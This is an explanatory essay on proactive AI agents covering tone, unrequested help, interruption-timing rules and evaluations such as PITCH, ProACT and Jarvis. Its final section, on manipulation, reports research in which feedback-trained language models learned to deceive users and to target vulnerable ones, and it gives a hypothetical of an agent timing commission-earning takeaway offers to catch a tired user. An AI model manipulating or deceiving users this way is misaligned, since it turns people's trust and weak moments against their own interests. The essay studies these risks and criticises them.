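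The receipt reminder implies a judgement about the shopper. Other remarks imply closeness or authority. Affectionate nicknames belong between friends, so a shop that uses one presumes a friendship. "Well done" usually comes from someone in a position to assess the other person's work, such as a teacher or a boss, and the user of an investing app has not given it that role. The bedtime reminder implies judgement, authority and closeness together, because it suggests that the user cannot manage their own sleep, that the phone may send them to bed, and that it cares whether they go.

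These remarks offend when the listener rejects what they imply, such as the speaker's right to judge them. Participants said they would accept some of the same treatment from people close to them, but one asked of an app, "Who are you to have that right?" This is why rewording a remark often fails. A designer can make "well done" warmer, funnier or more grammatical, but the praise still comes from something the user does not think has the right to judge them.

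When a friend fusses too much, we can usually tell them so, and they can apologise or explain. One participant contrasted this with an app, which offered no way to reply that a simple reminder would be enough. Another compared mothering software to "a parent you can't chat back to". Users can reply to agents built on language models, but this improves on the notifications of 2022 only if the reply changes what the agent sends the next evening.

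This account fits what participants said about their annoyance, but the study did not test it. Experiments have tested whether people take unrequested help as a judgement on their ability, which is one part of the account.

### Unrequested help and self-image

In psychology, a "self-threat" is an experience that challenges a person's sense of being capable or good. Dana Harari and Ofra Amir of the Technion in Israel measured self-threat in two experiments, reported in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. Both used vignettes, short written scenes that participants imagine themselves in.

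In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help with ideas, while others read that a message had popped up as they worked, saying "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was ChatGPT for half of the participants and a colleague called Taylor for the other half. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that, for example, the helper made them question their competence or was challenging their status.

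Unrequested help from ChatGPT scored 2.70 for self-threat, against 2.37 for help that the participant had requested. For help from Taylor, the colleague, the scores were 2.83 and 1.83, a gap three times as large. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from both. Harari and Amir suggest that people are used to trading favours with colleagues, which makes a colleague's help easier to accept, and that this comfort does not carry over to software.

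The effect for AI is statistically significant but small. Whether participants had asked for help explained less than 1% of the variation in how threatened they felt by ChatGPT. The average threat ratings were all well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant disagreed that the helper was a threat. Willingness to accept ChatGPT's help fell from 5.43 to 4.91 when participants hadn't asked for it, but most were still fairly willing.

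The second experiment is more useful for designers. Harari and Amir registered their plan in advance and gave 571 workers a similar scene with an invented PowerPoint assistant. The assistant either responded to a request for help, offered help unasked ("Would you like me to proceed?"), or said it had taken the liberty of drafting the presentation. Self-threat averaged 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft. The difference between the last two was not significant.

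Many proactive agents, including OpenAI's dots, propose an action and wait for approval. Waiting for approval protects the user's money and files, but on this evidence it does little to prevent offense, because the proposal itself implies that the user needs help.

These experiments have three limitations. Participants only imagined the help, so they never found out whether it was any good. The wording also differed between the requested and unrequested versions. When asked, the AI said it would be happy to help, but when it interrupted, it said "let me help you", which is close to an order. Finally, people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so they could not show that one caused the other.

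Earlier experiments by another group support this and suggest when the reaction is strongest. In a vignette study with 135 participants, *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) found that unrequested help raised self-threat more when the task mattered to a person's identity. A novelist is therefore less likely to feel threatened by an agent that books a parking space than by one that offers to revise a chapter. Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023), in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, tested 199 software developers and found that unrequested help threatened them only when the agent was more competent than they were. As coding agents improve, their unrequested help may therefore threaten more developers, even though greater accuracy will reduce many of the other problems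 with unprompted help.

A third experiment casts some doubt on self-image as the main explanation. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 92 people imagined that they were taking longer than usual over some code. In one version they asked an AI assistant to take over, and in the other the assistant spoke first: "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual". Satisfaction averaged 4.23 out of 7 for the requested help and 3.14 for the unrequested help, a much larger drop than Harari and Amir found in willingness to accept ChatGPT's help. People also reported a greater loss of confidence in their own skills when the help was unrequested. This was especially true of those who knew more about AI, so familiarity with the technology may not prevent the reaction.

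Lost confidence accounted for little of the damage, however. In a further analysis, unrequested help lowered people's intention to use the assistant by 1.64 points, and by 1.41 points after Diebel and colleagues allowed for the loss of confidence, so about six-sevenths of the drop had some other cause. A likely cause is that people felt they had lost control of their work. In both versions of the scenario, nobody would check the code before the assistant shared it with the team, but the user made that decision in the requested version, while the assistant announced it in the other. People may have minded this loss of control more than being called slow.

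Studies in which people use a proactive assistant are more encouraging. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with programmers and found significant benefits from adding a proactive chat assistant to their coding software, though the benefits varied with the assistant's design. A programmer who is slightly annoyed by an offer may forgive it if the suggestion fixes the bug. Vignette studies cannot capture this because participants only read about the help and don't benefit from it.

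Learners also responded well to an AI that spoke first. In *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), 81 people watched a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, with an AI mentor beside it. One version of the mentor waited for questions. The other sent short prompts at natural breaks in the material, then held back for a while to avoid overloading the learner. Learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the mentor that spoke first and 2.9 with the one that waited. More conversation does not prove more learning, but the result addresses a real difficulty, since many learners make little use of the help on offer and don't know when it would be useful, according to the Technical University of Munich's summary of the same title (2026).

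The person's role may explain why the results differ. Someone watching a lesson has already accepted that there is something they don't know, so a mentor's question implies nothing new about them. A consultant preparing slides for a client is supposed to be the expert, so the same offer of help can imply that they aren't. This explanation is consistent with Goutier and colleagues' finding about identity, but none of these studies compared the two roles directly.

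Harari and Amir propose several remedies for future research to test, including having the assistant affirm the user's competence before it offers help. Research on defensiveness gives this idea some support, but the complaints from 2022 suggest it could backfire badly. "You're doing a great job! Want some help with it?" would combine unrequested help with praise from an assistant that nobody asked to judge the work. A safer offer would describe the task without mentioning the user, such as "I can turn this spreadsheet into charts."

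### Choosing a tone

In the 2022 study's survey, 61% of respondents favoured plain, neutral language instead, meaning something between stiff formality and excitement. "Just tell me the weather", one participant said in an interview. "We don't need the fluff." Respondents could make more than one suggestion, and 48% mentioned circumstances that software should consider, such as the user's mood, personality or current activity, while 44% wanted machines to stay in their role as a tool or service. Some asked for ways to adjust how a system spoke to them. Their complaints later helped shape the duties of respect.

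The advice to stay in role was easier to apply to the apps of 2022, most of which had only one job. A proactive agent may look for a cheaper broadband deal, rearrange a dinner and chase a late invoice in the same afternoon, all under one name and in one message thread. A user who likes its jokes about dinner may not want one about an overdue mortgage payment, so the agent has to match its tone to the task as well as to the person.

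In March 2026, OpenAI admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that its previous everyday model could sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. The model had been telling people "Stop. Take a breath." When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring them that they were not broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users complained that such phrases made them feel "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

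This is a modern form of mothering, and it works the same way as the receipt reminder. People say "you're not broken" to someone who fears that they are, so the reassurance implies a fear that the user may never have had. OpenAI presented the new model's answer as getting straight to the point, but its first sentence still says that when people struggle with dating in the city, "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them", and it later adds that the cause is not a personal failure. The habit seems hard to train out. These answers were responses to users' questions, and the same reassurance would be stranger in an unprompted text to someone who had mentioned no problem.

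These findings do not show that everyone prefers an impersonal machine. Alberts and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate how much they liked a friendly or chatty tone, but used the ratings mainly to prompt reflection and analysed the respondents' explanations instead. Their participants were English-speaking adults thinking mostly about phone notifications, many of them promotional. When the workshops moved on to other systems, one group wanted a tutoring chatbot for young children to be casual, friendly and fun. The same group thought human-like behaviour more suitable in home assistants and in robot companions for older people. Another group warned that older people may be especially sensitive to being patronised, because others often talk down to them. Employees have also disagreed about a friendly agent at work.

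The user's mood matters too. Alberts and colleagues cite research in which human-like customer service chatbots made angry customers angrier. They also cite an analysis of 500 reviews of chatbot apps, in which users often found the bots "unnaturally supportive". But neutral language can also be wrong. A user who has just told an agent about a death in the family would probably find a brisk "Noted" worse than a slightly clumsy condolence.

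People's stated preferences may also differ from how they respond. Early research on computers as social actors seemed to support flattery by machines, but several participants in 2022 found it empty. HealthDay's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) reported experiments by Myra Cheng of Stanford and colleagues, in which people tended to consider flattering, overly agreeable chatbot answers more trustworthy. This is only indirect evidence about tone, because agreeing with someone is not the same as being warm towards them. The difference may arise because people resent flattery when they notice it but are influenced by it when they don't. If so, a company that keeps whichever tone gets the highest ratings could end up with one that flatters users skilfully.

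ChatGPT lets people adjust its warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, which is sensible given how much tastes vary. But many people never open the settings, and a new agent must send its first unprompted message before it knows much about what they like. A neutral tone is the better starting point because it implies the least about the user or the relationship. People who enjoy warmth lose very little, since they still learn that they need an umbrella, even without a joke about the rain.

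## Deciding when to interrupt

Even a clearly worded reminder to take an umbrella can buzz during a job interview, so an agent also needs a way to choose when to interrupt. Researchers have mostly relied on the rule that an agent should send a message only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting the recipient. That harm includes lost time and attention, mistakes, annoyance and embarrassment.

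An assistant can decide when to interrupt by estimating how likely the user is to want help, an approach much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental Microsoft assistant that worked inside the Outlook email program. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can make the next move.) Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked whether they wanted to. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

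*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys research on smart glasses, headsets and other always-on assistants, and organises it around the same rule. According to An, researchers between 1999 and 2017 rigorously worked out the downsides of interrupting people, but had no assistants that could do much. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents, but have rediscovered those downsides only in fragments, such as false alarms or mental effort. The two groups rarely cite each other.

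### The rule with numbers

Suppose an agent has a message ready. Four quantities decide whether to send it:

- p is the probability that the person wants the message.
- b is the benefit to them if they do.
- c is the interruption cost, which they pay either way.
- f is the extra cost of a false alarm, meaning an unprompted message or action that the person did not need or want.

Suppose an agent's message helps the user with probability p. Let b be the benefit if it helps, c the disruption that any message causes, and f the additional harm if it doesn't help. If staying silent has a value of zero, the expected value of speaking is pb − c − (1 − p)f, which is positive when p exceeds (c + f)/(b + f).

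Suppose, with invented values, that b = 10, c = 2 and f = 5 for someone at their desk. The threshold is then 7/15, so the agent should speak if the chance that the person wants the message is above about 47%. If the person is giving a presentation, c might rise to 9, which raises the threshold to 14/15, or about 93%. A message with an 80% chance of being welcome is worth sending to the person at their desk but not during the presentation. Once c is as large as b, no message is worth sending, even if the agent is certain the person wants it.

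If a designer left out false alarms by setting f to zero, the threshold at the desk would fall from 0.47 to 0.2, and the agent would speak even when four out of five such messages were unwanted.

Horvitz's own version is slightly more general. It gives a separate value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the software acts and whether the user wants it to. It can therefore account for the downside of staying silent, which grows when the user wants help and is in a hurry.

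Horvitz added the option of asking first. With the numbers above, acting is worth 8 if the user wants the action and −7 if not. Asking might be worth 6 and −3, because a question delays welcome help but is easier to dismiss than an unwanted appointment. The agent should then stay silent when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and two thirds, and act when p is above two thirds.

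Asking first may help less than this suggests, since Harari and Amir found that an offer of help threatened people's self-image about as much as a finished draft did.

### Why waiting can beat both speaking and silence

The agent could also hold the message until the presentation ends, instead of interrupting the speaker now or not delivering it at all. Suppose p is 0.8 and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8.

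| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Speak during the presentation | 0.8 × 10 − 9 − 0.2 × 5 | −2 |
| Never speak | | 0 |
| Speak afterwards | 0.8 × 8 − 2 − 0.2 × 5 | 3.4 |

Waiting slightly reduces the benefit to the person but spares them most of the interruption. It would be better than staying silent as long as the benefit was above 3.75.

Waiting can also be better when speaking at once would pass the threshold. If the person were only skimming a report, c might be 4. Speaking now would then be worth 3, which is better than staying silent but worse than waiting for the break. An agent that checks only whether a message is worth the interruption will therefore tend to speak too soon.

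Experiments support waiting for a break before interrupting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this idea from Horvitz's work to experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, who showed that the timing of notifications matters. Hamid, Li and Liang summarise this research in *When 2Talk* (2026), reporting that people interrupted in the middle of an activity take longer, make more errors, and feel more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between tasks.

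Delaying an offer by even a few seconds can help. Horvitz's team recorded how long several people spent reading an email before they opened the calendar themselves. People spent more time on longer emails, up to a point, so LookOut based the delay before its offer on the length of the message.

If an agent waits too long to interrupt, its message may become useless, as hotel prices are to friends who have already booked. *FLUID* (2026), a paper on assistants that guide people through tasks, gives each piece of help a window that opens at the first sign of need and closes when the help is no longer useful. Its timing score also varies within the window, because help that arrives just before it closes may be much less useful than help that arrives in good time.

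### What a working system has to estimate

A working system starts with signals about what the person is doing, such as the email they have open, their calendar, or the sound of a meeting. These are often poor evidence of whether someone is free. A calendar can show a free hour when its owner is visiting someone in the hospital. Transcription software often garbles names and numbers in speech, and these may be the details the agent needs to check.

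The system then estimates whether the person needs the message. Its probabilities have to be calibrated, so that people want about 80% of the messages it rates at 80%. *PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues, estimates the chance that someone needs help separately from the chance that they would accept it. This makes sense because people can need help and still resent the offer. *PRISM* also uses slower reasoning only in selected cases. On a public test set, it reduced false alarms by about 23% compared with strong rival methods.

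An agent can't estimate the probability of a need it doesn't know exists. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that rules like Horvitz's assume somebody has already listed the relevant goals and uncertainties. An agent might correctly conclude that its user doesn't want help with a flight booking, but never consider that the user's passport has expired. Its confidence about the booking isn't evidence that it has considered all the user's needs.

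Estimating the burden of an interruption is harder still, because people seldom report it. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden of an agent's questions in customer service. A language model scores each question, giving it one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it is avoidable because the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Human judges compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of cases, excluding ties, the conversation they said took more effort also had the higher score.

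The formula is a useful start, but it is based only on the conversation. A question would get the same score whether the user was sitting on a sofa or carrying a baby downstairs. Zhang and colleagues also leave open how much task success a user would give up to avoid one point of effort, because this varies between people and the agent doesn't know it in advance.

Next, the system chooses whether to speak now, later or never. An agent that monitors a conversation makes this choice repeatedly, so small chances of error add up. If it has a 3% chance at each turn of wrongly deciding to speak, and the right moment is 25 turns away, it has a 53% chance of speaking too early. Google Labs recommends that agents treat silence as an explicit decision because interrupting a developer in deep concentration has a real downside. This is sensible, but the agent then has to get the decision right hundreds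 of times a day.

Finally, the system should learn from how the user responds. LookOut watched whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading an email, and saved the email as an example of one that did or did not call for scheduling. This works for calendars because opening the calendar shows that the user wanted to schedule something. A proactive agent that texts about a cheaper broadband deal gets weaker evidence. A user who ignores the text may dislike the deal, dislike the interruption, or be busy. The agent also gets no response to the messages it held back, so it may never learn that the user would have welcomed one of them.

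An contrasts this with health apps, which can send or withhold prompts at random and compare what people do soon afterwards, using a validated outcome. A step counter can check whether someone went for a walk, but general assistants lack an equivalent measure. For example, there is no agreement on what an agent should measure after it mentions a scheduling conflict. An therefore treats evaluation as the main obstacle to progress and proposes a benchmark design that accounts for the disruption caused by interrupting.

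### In group chats, models speak too early

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, built a test of timing called PITCH. First, 89 people, mostly from university communities, chatted by text in groups of two to four. Each chat lasted 15 to 25 minutes and was about a research topic or a plan such as a weekend trip. Afterwards, participants wrote factual messages that could have helped their group. For each message, group members marked the best point to insert it and the range of points they would have accepted, or said that it should not appear. This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgements.

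Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models, some with more than one reasoning setting. In one version, a model saw the whole conversation and picked a place. In the realistic version, it saw one turn at a time, decided whether to speak, and could not take back a decision to speak. They also gave the realistic version to 56 paid volunteers who had not been in the chats.

| | Matched someone's best point | Fell in someone's acceptable range | Came before every acceptable range |
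|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole conversation visible | 57.8% | 92.7% | almost none |
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Volunteers, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | not reported |

The models can evidently recognise a good moment when shown what happened next, but predicting one is much harder for them. On average, they sent messages about a quarter of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the messages about halfway through. Only 1.0% of the models' live choices came too late for every participant. Giving the models the next five turns raised the share of choices that matched at least one participant's best point to only 22.4%.

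Where the models' reasoning was visible, they justified speaking by the message's relevance to the current turn in 92.8% of their explanations and considered waiting for a better turn in only 0.14%. They were applying the rule without its comparison between speaking now and speaking later.

Some of this earliness comes from the task, because the first yes is final and an agent that makes a small error at each turn will usually be early. The volunteers were often early too. The best model configuration matched a participant's best point 32.8% of the time, which was above the volunteers' average. Participants had an advantage over both the models and the volunteers because they marked the best points after the conversation had ended. PITCH therefore shows that live timing is hard for both people and models, and that many current models make it harder by not considering delay. Wang and colleagues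 suggest testing other prompts, which would show whether telling a model to consider waiting improves its timing.

The habit also appears outside group chat. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models act as teachers for debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often than human teachers, and tended to give whole solutions where the humans gave hints.

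In PITCH, group members all chose the same best point for only 30% of messages, so a single estimate of p or c does not describe a group well. However, 77% of messages had at least one point that everyone would accept, so an agent has a better chance of finding a point acceptable to everyone than one everyone considers ideal.

### Silence and delay in cars and group work

Hamid and colleagues tested selective silence in a simulated self-driving car, where an agent has many events to announce. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, rode as passengers wearing virtual-reality headsets. During one set of rides, the car's voice explained every event immediately. During the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7.

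| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective voice | Felt interruption, constant → selective | Usefulness, constant → selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | At once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
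| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Overall, participants felt less interrupted (2.14 against 3.71) and rated the selective voice's choices as more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50). But silence was almost certain to make people feel less interrupted, and it made the agent less useful. The delayed messages are better evidence for the rule because people found them much less disruptive than immediate ones and about equally useful, as expected from the worked example.

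Some passengers wanted messages that told them nothing new. One liked hearing about the emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Hearing "I see the pedestrian" reassures a nervous passenger, and an estimate based only on new information would leave out that benefit. People who trusted self-driving cars more at the start liked the selective voice more. Average trust in the voice's decisions was the same in both sets of rides, at about 4.95.

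The researchers chose all six responses in advance, so the study shows that people like good timing but does not show that software can achieve it. When participants rated each set of rides as a whole, they found the selective voice less disruptive, but its higher ratings for satisfaction and appropriateness were not statistically significant.

In *ProACT*, by contrast, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models decide when to speak. They assembled 3,244 moments from software discussions, meeting transcripts and synthetic conversations, half labelled as moments to speak and half as moments to stay silent. Their system first looks for a breakdown in the group's work, such as a forgotten constraint, an argument that keeps repeating, or a plan with no one in charge. If it finds one that the group is not already fixing, it writes a short message suited to that problem. Otherwise it stays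 silent.

Yang and colleagues compared ProACT with ordinary chat responses from five models, and a language model judge preferred ProACT on every measure. With GPT-5.4, ordinary chat responded at all the moments labelled for silence, while ProACT responded at 39.3% of them. ProACT also stayed silent at some moments labelled for speech. The judge accepted 83.5% of those silences, and the ones it rejected made up 4.7% of all moments labelled for speech.

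The comparison makes ProACT look somewhat better than it is, because ordinary chat just produces the next message. Speaking at 39.3% of the moments that need no help is also a lot in a real meeting, where most moments are like that. If 95 turns out of 100 needed no help, an agent with that rate would make about 37 unneeded remarks. The judge objected to only about one in ten of ProACT's choices at these moments, fewer than the labels counted as wrong, but that would still mean about ten bad remarks. Nobody in those conversations could react to the agent, so only a live trial could show how a team would respond to its remarks.

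### An agent that raises its hand

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent of the same name on live groups. The agent joins a video meeting as a visible participant, having read a document that the group is discussing. It listens for questions that the document answers and claims that it contradicts. By default, the agent speaks only after detecting the same problem twice, and it stays silent if someone in the group resolves the problem first. This pause gives people a chance to correct themselves, which they generally prefer to being corrected by others.

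Oh and colleagues first ran Jarvis on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers. When the speakers resolved a question or error themselves, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. It responded to 91% of unanswered questions and 77% of uncorrected errors. When the researchers removed the waiting and the check for self-correction, Jarvis spoke before the speaker's own correction in 80% of cases. In these tests, waiting helped Jarvis avoid unnecessary interruptions as well as badly timed ones.

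Twenty-three people took part in 14 live sessions with an agent called Jarvis. It prepared 164 contributions, of which 148 were correct, 15 partly correct and one wrong. In some parts of each session, Jarvis spoke when it found a gap in the conversation. In others, it raised a virtual hand and spoke only after the person leading the session said something like "go ahead, agent". Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred Jarvis to speak without asking, and eight said it depended. People rated the raised hand as less intrusive, but they always experienced it second and may have been getting used to Jarvis.

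When an agent raises a hand, the people in the room decide whether it speaks now or later, and they know much better than the agent how disruptive an interruption would be. The signal is also silent, so people can ignore it. However, waiting for permission delays the contribution. Jarvis typically waited 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine contributions expired after a minute without a response. In ten cases someone stated the fact while Jarvis was waiting, which made its contribution redundant but arguably achieved its purpose.

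The method suits a meeting with one person in charge. In these sessions, a member of the research team ran the meeting and knew to watch for the raised hand. A busy manager might not notice it. An agent that texts one person at home has no obvious equivalent, since even a silent badge on a phone can feel like nagging.

### What the rule leaves out

One participant in the Jarvis study found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected "over and over". The formula accounts poorly for this embarrassment, since it applies f only when a message is unwanted. A correction can embarrass someone precisely because it is right and everyone else is glad to hear it.

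A public correction also embarrasses one person for the benefit of others. Suppose it is worth 2 points to each of five colleagues and harms the person who made the mistake by 8. The total is positive, so under the rule the agent should speak. Recognition respect gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, since a small convenience for five people is a poor excuse for humiliating a sixth. The agent could instead message the speaker privately and let them correct themselves. A rule about timing leaves out this option because it only compares times to speak, not who will hear. Colleagues expect public correction to do more harm where there are differences in status, so a junior employee may need the private message most.

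An unprompted message can also create an obligation to reply. A notification that a parcel has arrived needs no reply, but "Shall I reschedule your dentist?" stays on a person's mind until they answer, and an agent's proposal for an unwanted meeting makes everyone invited work out how to decline. LookOut handled this well. If the user ignored its question, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Agents could also remove the need to reply by stating what will happen if the user does nothing, as long as that outcome is harmless: "I'll leave the appointment as it is unless you tell me otherwise."

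Each message makes the next one more disruptive, but the simple rule is applied to every message separately. With the desk values from the worked example and p at 0.6, a single message is worth 2 points. If each message makes the next worth a point less, the third is worth nothing and the fourth does more harm than good, but an agent that treats every message as the first will send them all. PITCH cannot detect this problem because it tests one contribution at a time.

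Too many interruptions may also cause users to miss later messages that matter. A user who mutes an agent after its fifth remark about broadband will also miss its warning about a cancelled train. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) models how people switch an AI's advice off and on again, so that a system can account for the risk of being switched off when deciding whether to offer advice. Some developers instead cap the number of interruptions. In tests with simulated customers, Zhang and colleagues found that a limit of one to three questions per task reduced demands on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score.

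An agent that speaks less often may be no less disruptive when it does speak. In the car study, both voices gave the same warning about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, but passengers found it more interrupting from the voice that usually spoke selectively, perhaps because they had come to expect silence from it. The difference was small and may not recur.

The rule also depends on who decides what counts as a benefit, and over what period. For Teo and colleagues' AI teachers, a finished solution is a large benefit if the aim is to solve today's problem, but may be a loss if the aim is to learn. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or choose how confident the software had to be before it asked or acted. Users are the right people to make this judgement, but few could put a number on the harm of an interrupted dinner, so most will keep the company's default.

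Kaur and colleagues draw on research about initiative at work, which finds that initiative helps when employees have discretion and can correct their mistakes. It tends to cause conflict when they exceed their role, even if they mean well. An assistant who is 95% sure that the boss would accept a contract still shouldn't sign it without permission. On this view, an agent should consider only actions it has permission to take, however confident it is that the user would approve of others.

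A company may also count its own gains as part of the benefit. Suppose a message is worth 10 points to the user, and the company adds another 10 because users who respond tend to keep their subscriptions. With the desk values of c and f, the threshold falls from 0.47 to 0.28. The agent will send messages that are, on average, bad for the people who receive them, and the company can still say that the agent speaks only when the expected benefit exceeds the harm.

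## How an agent that makes the first move can manipulate

An agent that counts its maker's gains as benefits may interrupt people too often. Worse, it may settle on wording and timing that get people to do things they would refuse if they thought them over. An agent that speaks first has more chances to find such wording and timing than one that waits for a question.

### What counts as manipulation

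*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a message from an AI system is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: the message bypassed their rational deliberation, it gave them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or the system attached a penalty to refusing. Examples include flattering people, making them feel guilty, hinting that their friends would disapprove, and threatening to stop talking to them.

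The agent benefits, in this sense, when the response improves its score on the objective its makers trained it to pursue. Kenton and colleagues use this condition to separate manipulation from mistakes. They don't require intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI system. Suppose a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "Leaving so soon?" If its makers trained it to prolong conversations and the line makes the user feel guilty enough to stay, the chatbot was manipulative. If it learned the phrase from novels and a longer chat doesn't improve its score, it made a mistake. The user feels equally guilty either way, so the definition is more useful to a developer tracing a cause than to a user deciding whether to complain.

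*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, nudging and coercion, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Suppose an agent's task is to move its user to a new broadband supplier. It would use rational persuasion if it gave the prices and terms, so that the user agreed only if the reasons held up. Nudging would change how the options appear, for example by putting the new supplier at the top of the list. Coercion would take options away, for example by refusing to pay the old supplier's bill. Deception would create a false belief, such as that the offer ends tonight.

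An agent can also manipulate people with the truth. An agent promoting a new contract might tell the user, "You always leave these things too late, and then you're cross with yourself." This may be accurate, but it persuades by making the user feel small rather than by showing that the contract is better. Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception also includes misleading silence. If a supplier pays commission and the user assumes that no cheaper one exists, an agent that never mentions a cheaper supplier would deceive the user.

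Kenton and colleagues' definition requires the user to respond, so it leaves out a guilt trip that they ignore. Akbulut and colleagues would still count it. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever an agent tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. Process harm fits better with recognition respect, because trying to bypass someone's judgement is disrespectful even when it fails.

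The definition is also too broad in some ways. Suppose a user asks an agent to help them stop smoking, and the agent's makers reward it for every smoke-free day. Just before the user walks past the tobacconist, the agent texts them a photograph of a diseased lung, and the user walks on. The message counts as manipulative because the agent benefits and the photograph worked through disgust instead of argument. Kenton and colleagues expected such results. They discuss graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and admit that their definition may also cover jokes and stories with a twist. They accept this because they would rather be aware of all such behaviour, even when it helps the person.

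The definition leaves out whether the user agreed to the method. If the user told the agent to shock them, the photograph is help they asked for, but if they asked only for a daily count of cigarettes avoided, the agent has frightened them without permission. A better working definition of manipulation is influence that serves the aims of an agent or its makers by bypassing, distorting or putting pressure on a person's reasoning in a way the person has not agreed to. Manipulation can be unintentional. Social dark patterns are manipulation that works through social cues.

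### What the first move adds

Suppose a shopping agent earns its maker a commission on takeaway meals, and its user is trying to spend less on them. A chatbot that only answers questions can promote a takeaway when the user asks about dinner, but a proactive agent can choose when to bring it up. It might write at 7.40 on a Thursday evening, because the user's calendar shows a meeting that overran and their last six orders came on similar days, and say "Long day? Your usual could be there by 8.15." The message is friendly and true, but it arrives when the user is least able to stick to their plan to spend less.

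Knowing a person well may also help an agent choose its words, but the evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects from personalisation. An agent with access to someone's calendar and past orders can often also work out when they are tired and hungry, which is different from knowing what they are like.

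The agent can also keep asking until the user agrees once. If each message has a 5% chance of producing an order, and the chances are independent, a message every evening for 30 days has a 79% chance of producing at least one. Each message may look harmless by itself. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes steering people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction" among the dark patterns of language models.

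People find it harder to refuse an agent they have a relationship with. Most people can easily dismiss an advert, but saying no to an agent that helped them through a bereavement may feel ungrateful. The agent can exploit this without mentioning the relationship, since the user already remembers it.

Speaking first has disadvantages for a manipulator too. People in the middle of a conversation expect to reply, but they can ignore an unexpected text. Repeated attempts also give them more chances to notice a pattern and mute the agent. Initiative gives an agent more opportunities to manipulate, but it may not make each attempt more effective.

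### Manipulation that nobody planned

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes several ways a language model could come to manipulate people. It could imitate the manipulation in novels and other training texts, which is too subtle for developers to filter out easily. It could also manipulate people because doing so helps it achieve some other goal. Training on human approval could lead to manipulation too, because it rewards whatever the raters like or believe.

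In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, comparable to a customer's thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

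Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products. But it does show why a developer could miss the problem. In a random sample of 100 conversations, only about two would involve a vulnerable user, and the other 98 would look fine.

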